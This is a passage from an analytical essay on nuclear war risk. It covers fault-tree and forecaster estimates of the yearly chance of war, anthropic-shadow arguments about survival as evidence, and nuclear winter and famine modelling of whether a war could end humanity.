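His later estimate, 1% a year for a major nuclear war from any cause, comes from a simpler argument. He thinks 10% a year is too high, given 66 years without a war. He thinks 0.1% is too low, because it would mean the world could carry on as it is for about a thousand years before a war became likely. At one major crisis every 66 years, that period would include about fifteen crises like the one in 1962, and he doubts the world would survive them all. That leaves 1%, by which he means anything from a third of a percent to 3%. The argument against 0.1% depends on accepting Kennedy's estimate of the risk over Bundy's.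 If each crisis has a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war, fifteen of them make war nearly certain, but at Bundy's 1 in 100 the chance is only 14%.

After Russia invaded Ukraine, Hellman raised his estimate. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022), he compared the risk before the invasion to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With a six-chambered revolver, that is a rise from about 1% a year to 17%. The war went on for at least three more years without nuclear use, but even at 17% a year, the chance of three years without nuclear use is more than half.

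Barrett and colleagues built a more detailed model of one kind of war, in which Russia or the United States launches its missiles because it wrongly believes that the other has already attacked. They represented it as a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The American warning procedure, which they assumed the Russian one resembles, has three levels:

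- A single type of sensor, such as a satellite, indicates a launch, and staff investigate. Between 1977 and 1983 this happened between 43 and 255 times a year.
- A second type of sensor, such as radar, appears to confirm the launch, and commanders assess the threat. In the same period this happened either twice a year or not at all.
- Commanders have high confidence that an attack is under way, and brief the president, who must decide whether to launch before the incoming missiles land. As far as is publicly known, this has never happened in the United States.

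In a crisis the standard of evidence drops, so an alarm from one type of sensor may be enough if staff can't explain it in time. Barrett and colleagues put the yearly chance of such a crisis at 0% to 6%, with 2% most likely, and assumed it would last 13 to 30 days. They ran their model 10,000 times, drawing each input at random from its plausible range. The mean yearly chance of inadvertent war was 2% and the median was 0.9%, but the 90% interval ran from 0.02% to 7%. If false alarms are dangerous only during a crisis, the median falls to 0.3%.

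The weakest input is the chance that a leader would launch in response to a convincing false alarm. No leader has ever done so, and Barrett and colleagues know of only one, in 1995, who faced the choice. For events that have never happened, they used the same uniform prior as Laplace's rule, which gives an average chance of one in three after a single case without a launch. They acknowledge that their approach is most questionable here. They also expect some of their inputs to be too high, though leaving out other routes to war lowers their total. The false alarm figures are old because the American authorities stopped publishing them in the mid-1980s.

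The historical record barely tests the model. The warning systems it describes had operated for 37 years without an inadvertent war. By the same reasoning as the 3.8% above, that rules out only a yearly risk over 8%, so the true risk could be four times the mean estimate and still fit the record. Barrett and colleagues also note that their median is close to Hellman's 1%, but this is less reassuring than it sounds, because Hellman's figure covers every cause of a war between the two countries and theirs covers only one. If both were right, deliberate war would add almost nothing to the risk.

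Such models are more useful for comparing policies. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to recognise a false alarm, and the model's median risk would fall from 0.9% a year to 0.3%. That threefold reduction could be roughly right even if both figures were much too high. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a review by a committee of American scientists, supports this use. The committee concluded that there is little direct evidence from which to estimate the probability of nuclear war, that analysts often have only expert opinion for parts of the problem, and that relative risks may help decision makers more than absolute ones. It didn't reject the methods, and its 2024 follow-up still treats the probability of a scenario as a chain of conditional probabilities.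 Governments may not make even these comparisons in practice. A RAND report on inadvertent war found that the United States did not appear to have any consistently used method for assessing the risk.

### Asking experts and forecasters

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it jointly with the Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk. They asked 110 experts, 41 superforecasters and 401 members of the public for the probability that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median estimate was 5% among experts, 1% among superforecasters and 10% among the public.

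The participants typically spent nine hours on two surveys and wrote thousands of words explaining their forecasts. But the experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers running from 1% to 18.5%. They were also volunteers. Williams and colleagues emailed 514 specialists and advertised through professional networks. Of the 239 people who registered, 171 had enough experience and 110 finished the first survey. Few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. The researchers also had to drop at least one answer from 50 of the 151 participants because it contradicted their other forecasts or their written reasoning.

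The survey also asked how particular events would change the forecast. The median expert saw a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would slightly more than double the risk of nuclear catastrophe. The median expert saw only a 5% chance of fighting between Russia and the United States that killed more than 500 people in a year, but thought it would triple the risk of catastrophe, from 5% to about 15%. The median superforecaster thought such fighting would nearly triple the risk, to about 3%. So the superforecasters' estimate is low partly because they seem to think that even open fighting between the two largest nuclear powers would very probably end without 10 million nuclear deaths, a much more optimistic view than Kennedy's of the 1962 crisis.

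Williams and colleagues asked both groups whether deterrence is fragile or robust, and whether a nuclear strike would bring nuclear retaliation. They found no statistically significant difference between the groups' answers, so people can apparently agree about how deterrence works and still differ by a factor of five in their estimates of how likely it is to fail.

The table puts the survey beside earlier ones that Williams and colleagues collected, with each median converted to a yearly risk.

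| Respondents | What has to happen | Median | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | A nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 12 nuclear experts, 2022 tournament | At least 10% of humanity dead by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | The same | 4% | 0.05% |
| 110 experts, 2024 | More than 10 million dead by 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
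| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | The same | 1% | 0.05% |

Senator Richard Lugar's 2005 survey is the only one whose forecast period has ended. No nuclear attack happened, but a 20% forecast implies an 80% chance of that, so the result is only slight evidence against the experts. Most of them were thinking of attacks by terrorists rather than governments, and Barrett and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire's design raised their estimates.

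The superforecasters' estimate of the yearly risk was about 0.05% both for a war that kills 10 million people and for one that kills 800 million, though the smaller war should be a good deal more likely. This may be because the two groups of superforecasters were not identical and answered two years apart. But it is also possible that people asked about a terrible nuclear war give much the same small number whatever the death-toll threshold. If so, the figures are a poor guide to how the risk falls as the death toll rises, which we need to know to estimate the risk of extinction.

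For a narrower pilot study, the Carnegie Endowment held three workshops in 2024 on crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. A total of 36 specialists and skilled forecasters took part. Each scenario began with an imaginary incident in 2029 that killed 25 people. Participants estimated the chance of moving from each stage to the next: 100 more deaths, the adversary putting its nuclear forces on alert, the adversary using nuclear weapons in the region, the United States using nuclear weapons, and a nuclear strike on an American state.

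Their answers differed by many orders of magnitude. In one China scenario, the highest and lowest estimates of the chance of a strike on an American state were twenty orders of magnitude apart. Multiplying five steps accounts for some of this, since someone who gives each step 10% ends up with a figure 100,000 times higher than someone who gives each step 1%. Some participants also struggled with conditional probability. They also disagreed about how a war would escalate. On average, each was more than 70% sure which sequence of stages an all-out war would follow, yet in every scenario the group named at least five different sequences. Specialists and forecasters showed no consistent difference, so asking only one of these groups would not have resolved the disagreement.

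### Does any comparison fit?

Every estimate so far extrapolates from the years since 1949, false alarms, or crises like the one in 1962. A critic can say that none of these is a fair comparison for the next war. Most of the record comes from a contest between two superpowers, but nine states now have nuclear weapons, and several of the most likely wars would involve neither Russia nor the United States. If these past events are the wrong class to compare with, their base rate may not give even a rough estimate of the risk.

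Hellman replies that partial failures can reveal a danger before any disaster has happened, and gives the supersonic airliner Concorde as an example. It had no fatal crash until July 2000, but by then its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of Concorde's tyre failures had punctured a fuel tank. The crash began with a burst tyre and a ruptured tank. Hellman adds that even a very crude estimate can be useful, because a yearly risk of 1 in 100 million would be tolerable and a risk of 1 in 100 would not.

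The analogy has limits, some of which Hellman accepts. Unlike burst tyres, crises vary in severity, and it is often hard to tell which of two was worse. Engineers could also have estimated the probability of the later steps using data from other aircraft, such as how often leaking fuel catches fire. For nuclear war, Hellman suggests using war games and conventional wars that deterrence failed to prevent, but nobody knows how closely a general's decisions in an exercise match those of a president who may be about to kill millions of people. His reply shows that near misses are evidence of danger, but not that we can use them to distinguish a yearly risk of 1% from one of 0.1%.

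The Carnegie Endowment defends forecasting on different grounds. It attributes the enormous spread in the results to real ignorance about how wars escalate, which would exist even if nobody made forecasts. Leaders also act on such numbers anyway. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence agencies judged in autumn 2022 that there was a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. Russia withdrew its troops that November, so nobody can know whether that estimate was reasonable.

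New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, after these studies were done. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Neither Hellman's model nor Barrett and colleagues' has an input for the number of warheads, so in those models the treaty's end can raise the chance of war only indirectly, by making crises more frequent or leaders quicker to believe an alarm. Larger arsenals would more directly affect how destructive a war became. Participants in the 2024 survey made their forecasts while the treaty was in force, but its expiry date was public, and those who worried most about a nuclear catastrophe often cited the weakening of arms control. Their estimates up to 2045 should therefore already include some allowance for the treaty's expiry, and raising them further would risk counting the same danger twice.

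## Does having survived so far show that the danger is small?

The 77 years without a nuclear war limit how high the yearly risk can be, but this inference assumes that someone could have observed a different outcome. If a war in 1962 had killed everyone, nobody would now be counting the years since. Anyone who checks the record will find no human extinction from any cause, whether the world is safe or dangerous.

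Statisticians call this kind of problem a selection effect. Sandberg, in *Observer selection effects*, gives the example of Abraham Wald, who advised on where to add armour to aircraft in the Second World War. Wald recommended armouring the places where returning aircraft had no bullet holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back. Similarly, anyone who estimates the risk of human extinction from the historical record is looking at a world where humanity survived.

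### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this leads people to underestimate the most destructive hazards. The "shadow" is the set of histories that leave no survivors to observe them. In the paper's simplest model, P is the chance that a disaster strikes during some period, and Q is the chance that humanity survives it. In the paper's example, P is 50% and Q is 10%.

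Imagine 1,000 planets like that. The disaster misses 500 of them and strikes the other 500, and people survive on 50 of those. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or 9.1%, have the disaster in their past. The true chance was 50%, which is 5.5 times higher. In general, the share of surviving planets with a disaster on record is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The table adds 1,000 safer planets, where P is 10% and the disaster is just as deadly.

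| | Dangerous planets | Safer planets |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of the disaster | 50% | 10% |
| No disaster | 500 | 900 |
| Disaster, with survivors | 50 | 10 |
| Disaster, no survivors | 450 | 90 |
| Surviving planets with a disaster on record | 9.1% | 1.1% |

If the survivors on the dangerous planets pooled their records and took them at face value, they would estimate their risk at 9.1%, which is lower than the risk on the safer planets. Survivors underestimate the risk by more when the disaster is more likely to kill everyone. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

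They were mainly concerned with asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, but Sandberg extends the argument to nuclear war. In his model, the world moves at random between levels of international tension, and from the worst level it can fall into a war that kills everyone. People in surviving worlds therefore see a past in which tension eased more often than the true odds would suggest. He concludes that estimates of nuclear risk may be too low. Nobody can tell by how much, because that depends on how likely the worst level of tension is to lead to such a war, and no surviving world has had one.

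### Why survival still counts

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The factor of 5.5 comes from assuming that the true chance is 50% and working out what survivors will typically find. Someone estimating a risk has to reason in the other direction, from what she has found to the true chance.

Suppose she doesn't know which type of planet she lives on and initially thinks the two equally likely. If she finds no disaster on record, 900 safer planets and 500 dangerous ones in the table fit her evidence, so the odds are 1.8 to 1 that hers is safer. If she finds a disaster, the odds are 5 to 1 that hers is dangerous. The odds would be the same if the disaster never killed anybody (90% against 50%, and 50% against 10%), because the deaths remove the same share of struck planets, nine in ten, from both types.

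Over a longer history, survival and the record of disasters can point to different levels of risk. Suppose humanity has lived through ten such periods, with one disaster. Surviving all ten is 154 times as likely if the risk of disaster is 10% per period as if it is 50%. Given that humanity survived, finding exactly one disaster favours the 50% risk by about 4 to 1, which is the effect that worried Ćirković and colleagues. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour the lower risk by about 40 to 1. One head in ten tosses favours a 10% chance of heads over a 50% chance by the same ratio. In Thomas's view, people who believe in the anthropic shadow interpret the disaster correctly but overlook the evidence from survival.

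If any disaster would kill everyone, our survival is the only evidence we have about the risk. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war that killed everyone since 1949 was either 1% or 90%. In both cases, anyone alive today would find that no such war had happened, but the chance that anyone would be alive is 99% in the first case and 10% in the second. Someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely should now be about 91% confident in the 1% figure.

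Thomas answers the objection that we couldn't have observed anything other than our own survival. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no danger of extinction. Jill could have found Earth dead, so when she finds it alive, she reasonably concludes that fatal disasters there are rarer than she might have feared. Jack knows everything Jill knows about Earth's history. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and it is hard to see how that could give either of them evidence about volcanoes or wars.

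Survivorship bias is still a mistake in other cases. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives are no evidence about the diet's effects, because he would have found some even if the diet were bad for them. But if he randomly picks ten young people who eat the diet and all of them reach 100, that is excellent evidence that the diet is good for them. Thomas's argument implies that humanity's survival is more like the second study.

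Still, a short run of luck proves little. Dynomight, in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, imagines someone who juggles chainsaws every weekend for a few months, then announces that this is safe. His friends are right to disagree, but only because they had strong reasons to think it dangerous and a few months is too little evidence to outweigh them. Dynomight thinks 62 uneventful years should likewise lower our estimate of nuclear risk, but only modestly.

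### What each side has to assume

The two sides disagree about whether a person should treat her own existence as evidence or take it for granted. If she takes it for granted that observers exist, she can learn far less about the danger from humanity's survival than if she treats their existence as something that might not have happened.

The size of the universe can matter too. Suppose there are a million planets like Earth, either all dangerous or all safer. Some planets will have survivors in either case. A person who reasons as if she were picked at random from the survivors was bound to find herself on a surviving planet, so her survival is no evidence of which hypothesis is true, and the shadow returns. But some philosophers hold that one's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more people exist, a principle called the self-indication assumption. On the figures in the table,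 910,000 planets would have survivors if all were safer and 550,000 if all were dangerous. Weighting the two hypotheses by those numbers gives exactly the ordinary answer again.

Under the rival principle, the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of some group of observers. This produces the anthropic shadow only in certain cases, such as the large universe above when the group includes only survivors. The forum post *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* argues that self-sampling doesn't support the popular claim that surviving the Cold War isn't evidence of anything.

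Thomas's *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021) tries to avoid settling these questions first. It starts from the principle that people should normally match their confidence to the chances they know. If a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, a person should be 50% confident of heads. Otherwise she would have to ask, before every toss, whether heads might lead to more people being born. That seems a lot to accept in order to keep the anthropic shadow. Thomas has the stronger argument, though philosophers still dispute the principles involved.

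The dispute has affected one practical question, whether particle accelerators could destroy the world. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that they were safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon at higher energies for 4.5 billion years without harm. Ćirković and colleagues replied that this is not reassuring, since we could not have observed a catastrophe that destroyed us. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, had already tried to avoid this problem by considering when the Earth formed. If some cosmic process often destroyed whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded with 95% confidence that such events happen less than once every 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas thinks this indirect method is unnecessary,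 because the 13.7 billion years for which our region has survived give a stronger limit of once every 4.5 billion years.

### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

The age of a species limits how high its extinction risk can have been, by the same logic as the 3.8% limit on the yearly risk of nuclear war. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) applies this to *Homo sapiens*, assuming a constant risk. With a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, a species would have only a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the paper treats any higher natural risk as practically ruled out. A less strict standard or a longer history gives a lower limit.

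| Length of the record | Yearly risk that gives a 1 in 10 chance of lasting so long | Yearly risk that gives a 1 in 1,000,000 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (modern human fossils from Ethiopia) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (fossils from Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Even the highest of these limits, 1 in 14,000 a year, is only about 0.7% a century, so natural risks could account for very little of Ord's estimate of 1 in 6.

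Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then tested whether selection could have biased their result. A species can date fossils only after it reaches some stage such as language, writing or science. If reaching that stage always takes a very long time, every species that studies its own past will find that it has survived for a long time. They modelled four ways a species could reach the stage: by chance at a constant rate, by chance at a rising rate, through a series of steps, or after a fixed time.

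If the extinction rate is constant, selection raises the limit only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000, however long species like ours tend to take to produce scientists. If such species typically died out within 1,000 years, the few that ever produced scientists would mostly have done so within the first thousand years or so. Those scientists would find a past about 200 times shorter than ours.

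The fixed-time model can make our record of survival worthless as evidence. If science can't arise before a species is 195,000 years old, its scientists will always find a past at least that long, however dangerous the world is. The rising-rate and many-step models have a similar effect if they make early science almost impossible. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is less than 1 in 200 million, and anyone who accepts that we were that lucky should give at least as high a probability to the idea that science could arise within 10,000 years. They also note that some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

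Thomas argues that even the fixed-time model needs no correction, because the correction takes for granted that humans lasted long enough to become scientists, and that survival is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. Including this evidence restores the original limits. The two analyses therefore differ in method but support nearly the same limits.

Other species provide a separate check, because most of them could have died out and humans would still be here to study their fossils. Even a high estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Supervolcanoes are a closer test. One estimate is that the smaller ones erupt once every 17,000 years. Few of these eruptions can be deadly enough to cause extinction, but even if all of them were, the risk would be just within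 the limit of 1 in 14,000 a year. Ćirković and colleagues cite a theory that the Toba eruption in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago, left only around 1,000 people alive. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, and that most other great apes show no population collapse at the time. If humans had survived only by a fluke, many of those apes should have suffered badly too.

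### Why the limit doesn't cover newer dangers

The 1 in 14,000 limit applies only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history, so it doesn't cover nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or advanced AI. By the same one-in-a-million standard, 77 years without a nuclear war rules out only a yearly risk above 16%, a limit more than 2,000 times higher. The limit is so much higher because the record is short, not because of selection.

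Some hazards are partly natural. For example, modern travel could spread a new disease much further than in the past. The limit still helps here, because anyone who puts the extinction risk from natural disease at 1 in 1,000 a year must believe that modern conditions have raised it at least 14-fold.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, and illustrate this with the Cuban missile crisis. If the chance of nuclear war in 1962 was one in three, the low end of Kennedy's range, and one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, the extinction risk that year was 1 in 3,000. That is more than four times their most cautious upper limit for natural risk. But Bundy's estimate of 1 in 100 gives a risk of 1 in 100,000, well below that limit. The 1 in 1,000 is also only an assumption, so the example shows only that human-made risk could have exceeded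 natural risk.

### Disasters that leave witnesses

Selection is a serious worry only if a disaster would leave few people to record it. Suppose there was a 50% chance of a nuclear war by now, and consider everyone alive today across many such worlds. If a war would leave 99% of humanity alive, about half of those people would find no war in their past, which matches the true chance of no war. If it would leave 3 billion of 8.2 billion people alive, 73% would find none. If it would leave only 5,000 alive, practically everyone would find none.

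The student essay *Nuclear fine tuning* therefore extends the argument to any disaster that would greatly reduce the population, and Sandberg agrees that the bias remains if a war would leave far fewer observers. Neither point gives much reason to distrust the record on limited wars, so even someone who fully accepts the shadow argument should treat 77 years without a small nuclear war as ordinary evidence that such wars are uncommon.

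This also makes it harder to explain away the near misses. If each of the Lancet Commission's 21 close calls independently had a 25% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of escaping all of them would be about 0.2%. One explanation is that only the lucky worlds still have people in them, but a participant in the forum discussion *Nuclear war anthropics* accepts that this is less appealing if most people would survive a war. It is more likely that 25% is too high, or that the incidents were not independent.

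Presumably only a small share of possible nuclear wars would kill everyone. If that share is one in a hundred, the other 99 would leave survivors, so the absence of nuclear wars since 1949 is evidence about how often they begin. Selection hardly affects that evidence. But we can't learn from a history with no nuclear wars whether the share that would kill everyone is one in a hundred or one in a million.

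## Could a nuclear war end humanity?

To judge what share of nuclear wars would kill everyone, analysts have to start with the explosions and trace their effects. In the largest war that climate scientists commonly model, the explosions alone would kill about 360 million people, or 5% of humanity. Fallout would add to the deaths, but the larger radioactive particles drop out of the air within about a day, so the worst contamination would be close to the targets.

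A nuclear war would probably have to change the climate to threaten people in countries that nobody attacked. In the theory of nuclear winter, burning cities send soot high into the atmosphere, the soot blocks sunlight for years, and harvests fail. Even then, humanity would end only if the famine and the chaos around it killed practically everyone, or if the survivors never rebuilt.

The most thorough recent review of this chain is the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress ordered. Its committee ran no models of its own and gave no probability for any outcome. It judged that scientists understand the climate fairly well but know much less about how countries would use their weapons, how cities would burn, and how ecosystems and societies would respond.

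### Would the smoke rise high enough?

The amount of soot depends first on how many warheads hit cities. The standard worst case is 150 million tonnes, from 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each, all aimed at cities in the United States, Russia, China, Japan and western Europe. The National Academies committee thinks governments would use only about half their warheads and keep the rest for defence against other countries. Its largest scenario has 2,000 detonations. If half of those hit cities, with similar yields, and soot is proportional to the number of warheads that hit cities, the total would be about 34 million tonnes, less than a quarter of the worst case.

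The cities also have to burn fiercely. The Hiroshima bomb started a firestorm, in which separate fires merge into one rising column that draws in air from all sides and burns nearly everything combustible. The fire at Nagasaki covered only about a quarter as much area as the one at Hiroshima, perhaps because there was less to burn and hills shielded part of the city. Modern cities contain different materials, and nobody knows how well their rubble would burn.

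The height the smoke reaches matters even more. In the lower atmosphere, rain washes most of it out within a week or so. In the stratosphere, the dry layer that begins between 7 and 20 kilometres up, soot can stay for years. Sunlight also heats dark soot, which makes the air around it rise further. After the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, smoke rose from 14 kilometres to about 30 in roughly two months. The National Academies committee estimates that about a quarter of the smoke from those fires reached the stratosphere, though the uncertainty is almost as large as the estimate. Only about 2.5% of that smoke was black carbon, the soot that absorbs sunlight best. Some simulations of nuclear war assume pure black carbon, which would rise higher and stay up longer.

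The sharpest dispute is about a regional war between India and Pakistan. Modellers usually assume that 100 small warheads would put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. In 2018 Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, simulated how the fires would spread and how the smoke would rise. In their simulation only about 0.8 million tonnes entered the stratosphere, and the cooling was much weaker. Robock and colleagues, who had been modelling nuclear winter for years, objected that the simulated district held too little fuel for a firestorm. Reisner's team replied in 2019 with a simulation that had far more fuel. It produced a firestorm, but they still concluded that little soot would reach the stratosphere.

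However, the Los Alamos team simulated a dry plume. When water vapour condenses into cloud, it releases heat that can lift smoke several kilometres higher. Tarshish and Romps concluded in 2022 that smoke from a firestorm needs this heat to reach the stratosphere, so dry simulations can't settle the question. But rain forming inside the plume also washes out some of the soot. The estimate of 0.8 million tonnes is therefore probably too low, though 5 million may also be wrong.

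Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. Ross suspects that the laboratories have a stake in the answer, since a first strike looks much less attractive if its smoke would cause famine in the attacker's own country. Some participants in the 2022 tournament were instead suspicious of the scientists who predict nuclear winter. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes one team's remark that most nuclear winter research seems to come from people who have campaigned for arms control. Both suspicions may be fair, but neither is evidence about how high the smoke would rise. A United Nations panel is expected to publish its own assessment in 2027.

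### From cooling to famine

For small amounts of soot, each million tonnes lowers the average global temperature by up to about 0.27°C, so 5 million tonnes would cool the world by about 1.4°C. Larger amounts have less effect per tonne, because once the smoke is thick, adding more blocks little extra light. Curves that the National Academies committee fitted to the simulations level off at about 10°C of cooling, twice that of the last ice age, whereas 150 million tonnes would cause 40°C of cooling at the initial rate. Robock and colleagues had found cooling on an ice-age scale in 2007, but the relationship between soot and cooling for the largest wars comes mainly from one set of simulations, which Toon and colleagues published in 2019.

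Modellers also disagree about how long the cold would last. If 5 million tonnes of soot reached the stratosphere, the amount there would fall to 37% of its starting level in two or three years in one model and in about eight years in another. After five years, roughly 14% of the soot would remain in the first model and 54% in the second. For people living on stored food, the length of the cold could matter as much as the temperature.

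In 2022 a team of climate, crop and fishery modellers estimated how many people each country could feed in the second year after a war, once its stores had run out. They assumed that international trade in food stops and that people eat half the grain now fed to livestock. They also assumed that each country feeds as many people as it can at a subsistence level and gives the rest nothing. The table shows some of their results, for the 2010 population of 6.7 billion.

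| Soot | Warheads on cities | Immediate deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million (4%) |
| 16 million tonnes | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million (14%) |
| 37 million tonnes | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion (31%) |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion (37%) |
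| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion (80%) |

The last row is the source of the often-quoted estimate that a war between the United States and Russia would kill more than 5 billion people.

The shortage in the top row reflects the loss of trade more than the cold. The same team calculates that stopping trade without any war would leave about 5% of people short of food. The figure in that row is slightly lower, at 4%, because it assumes people eat some of the grain normally fed to animals. If countries shared food equally, everyone could eat enough after a war that produced 5 million tonnes of soot. The same would be true even at 47 million tonnes if people also ate all the feed grain and wasted no food at home.

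If a war put 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere, crop calories would fall by around 90% in the third and fourth years, and there would be too little food for everyone however it was shared. In most countries, equal rations would provide less energy than a body needs at rest, so more people would die than if a minority were fed properly.

The simulations leave out some factors that would increase food production and others that would reduce it. Farmers in them don't switch to hardier varieties, build greenhouses or move to warmer land. But they also never run out of fuel or fertiliser, and no killing frost destroys a crop. The simulations also omit damage to the ozone layer. Bardeen and colleagues calculated in 2021 that 150 million tonnes of soot could destroy as much as 75% of the world's ozone. Ultraviolet light at the surface would rise above its normal level about eight years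 after the war, as the smoke cleared and farming began to recover.

### Why most analysts expect survivors

Even in the table's worst case, the world could feed about 1.4 billion people, which is more than were alive in 1800. Extinction, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, would require more than 99.999% of those people to die as well.

Food losses would also be very uneven. In the worst case, available calories fall by about 99% in the United States, Russia and China, but by 65% in India. Australia's wheat harvest holds up or even grows, and New Zealand does better than most. The National Academies committee's scenarios are all wars in the Northern Hemisphere. Smoke from such a war would take about two years to peak over the far south, where the surrounding ocean would also moderate the cold. Tournament participants added that some people live on remote Pacific islands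 or Arctic tundra that nobody would bother to attack.

People could also make food that needs little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed and protein from microbes that feed on natural gas. The famine modellers doubt that anyone could switch to them on the necessary scale by the second year. But to prevent extinction, these foods would only have to keep some communities alive, which is much easier than feeding billions.

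These are good reasons to expect survivors, but a single cause could wipe out all the refuges. Suppose ten regions could each support people through the winter, and each has a 50% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all ten die out is about 1 in 1,000. If one cause, such as an unexpectedly long winter, decides the fate of all ten, the chance is 1 in 2. In reality, their fates would presumably be partly linked. Australia, for instance, could grow plenty of wheat in a cold year, but its farms depend on imported fuel and machinery, and starving people from Asia would probably try to get there.

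There is much less evidence about whether survivors could rebuild. The famine modellers estimated how many calories would be available, but not whether governments would still function, whether survivors would fight over the harvest, or whether anyone could restart a fertiliser plant. Survivors might be able to rebuild because people industrialised once already, starting from fewer than a billion, and survivors would also have books, scrap metal and some trained engineers. But they might struggle because earlier generations have used up the most accessible coal and oil. Neither argument gives much idea of the probability.

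Larger arsenals would make a nuclear war worse, but cooling levels off as soot increases, so twice as much soot would cause less than twice the cooling. The extra soot would still make the cold last longer, and some simulations suggest that a big enough war could expand snow and sea ice so much that the cold lasted for about a century. Countries with spare warheads might also aim some at the southern countries that now look like refuges.

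### A worked estimate

Suppose there is a 5% chance this century of a nuclear war that kills at least a tenth of humanity. That is between the median estimates of the tournament's superforecasters (4%) and its nuclear specialists (8%). The total risk then depends on how likely such a war is to end humanity.

| Chance that the war ends humanity | Total risk this century | A published estimate close to it |
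|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0005% | None of those discussed here |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015: 0.005% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.05% | Tournament superforecasters: 0.074% |
| 1 in 50 | 0.1% | Ord: 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.5% | Tournament nuclear specialists: 0.55% |

Raising the chance of nuclear war from 4% to 8% doubles the total risk, but raising the chance that such a war would end humanity from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 multiplies it by a hundred, and a change that large is hard to rule out on present evidence. Ord's 0.1% estimate includes permanent collapse as well as extinction, so if he accepted the 5% chance of war, he would have to put the chance of a war causing extinction below 1 in 50.

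The tournament forecasts show the same pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute also published medians for other groups, and the table lists their implied chances of extinction alongside those of the superforecasters and nuclear specialists.

| Group | A tenth of humanity dead, by 2100 | Fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 | Implied chance of extinction, given catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
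| Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Experts in other fields | 8% | 0.19% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear specialists | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |
| Experts on existential risk in general | 7.2% | 0.7% | 9.7% |
| College graduates (public survey) | 10% | 2% | 20% |

The chance of catastrophe varies by a factor of 2.5 between the groups, and the implied chance of extinction by a factor of ten. The nuclear specialists and the experts in other fields gave the same 8% for catastrophe, so their threefold disagreement about extinction is entirely about what happens afterwards. (There were only about a dozen nuclear specialists, so a few different answers could have moved their median a good deal.)

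The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the gap between the superforecasters and the nuclear specialists may have more to do with nuclear winter than with the chance of war. That seems right but incomplete. The explosions in even the largest modelled war would kill only about 5% of humanity, so most people who imagine a war that kills 10% must already be assuming a serious famine. They still disagree about how severe the famine would become and whether the last billion or so people could survive it. Better fire and climate models could narrow the disagreement about severity, but nobody has a tested model of whether those last people would survive.

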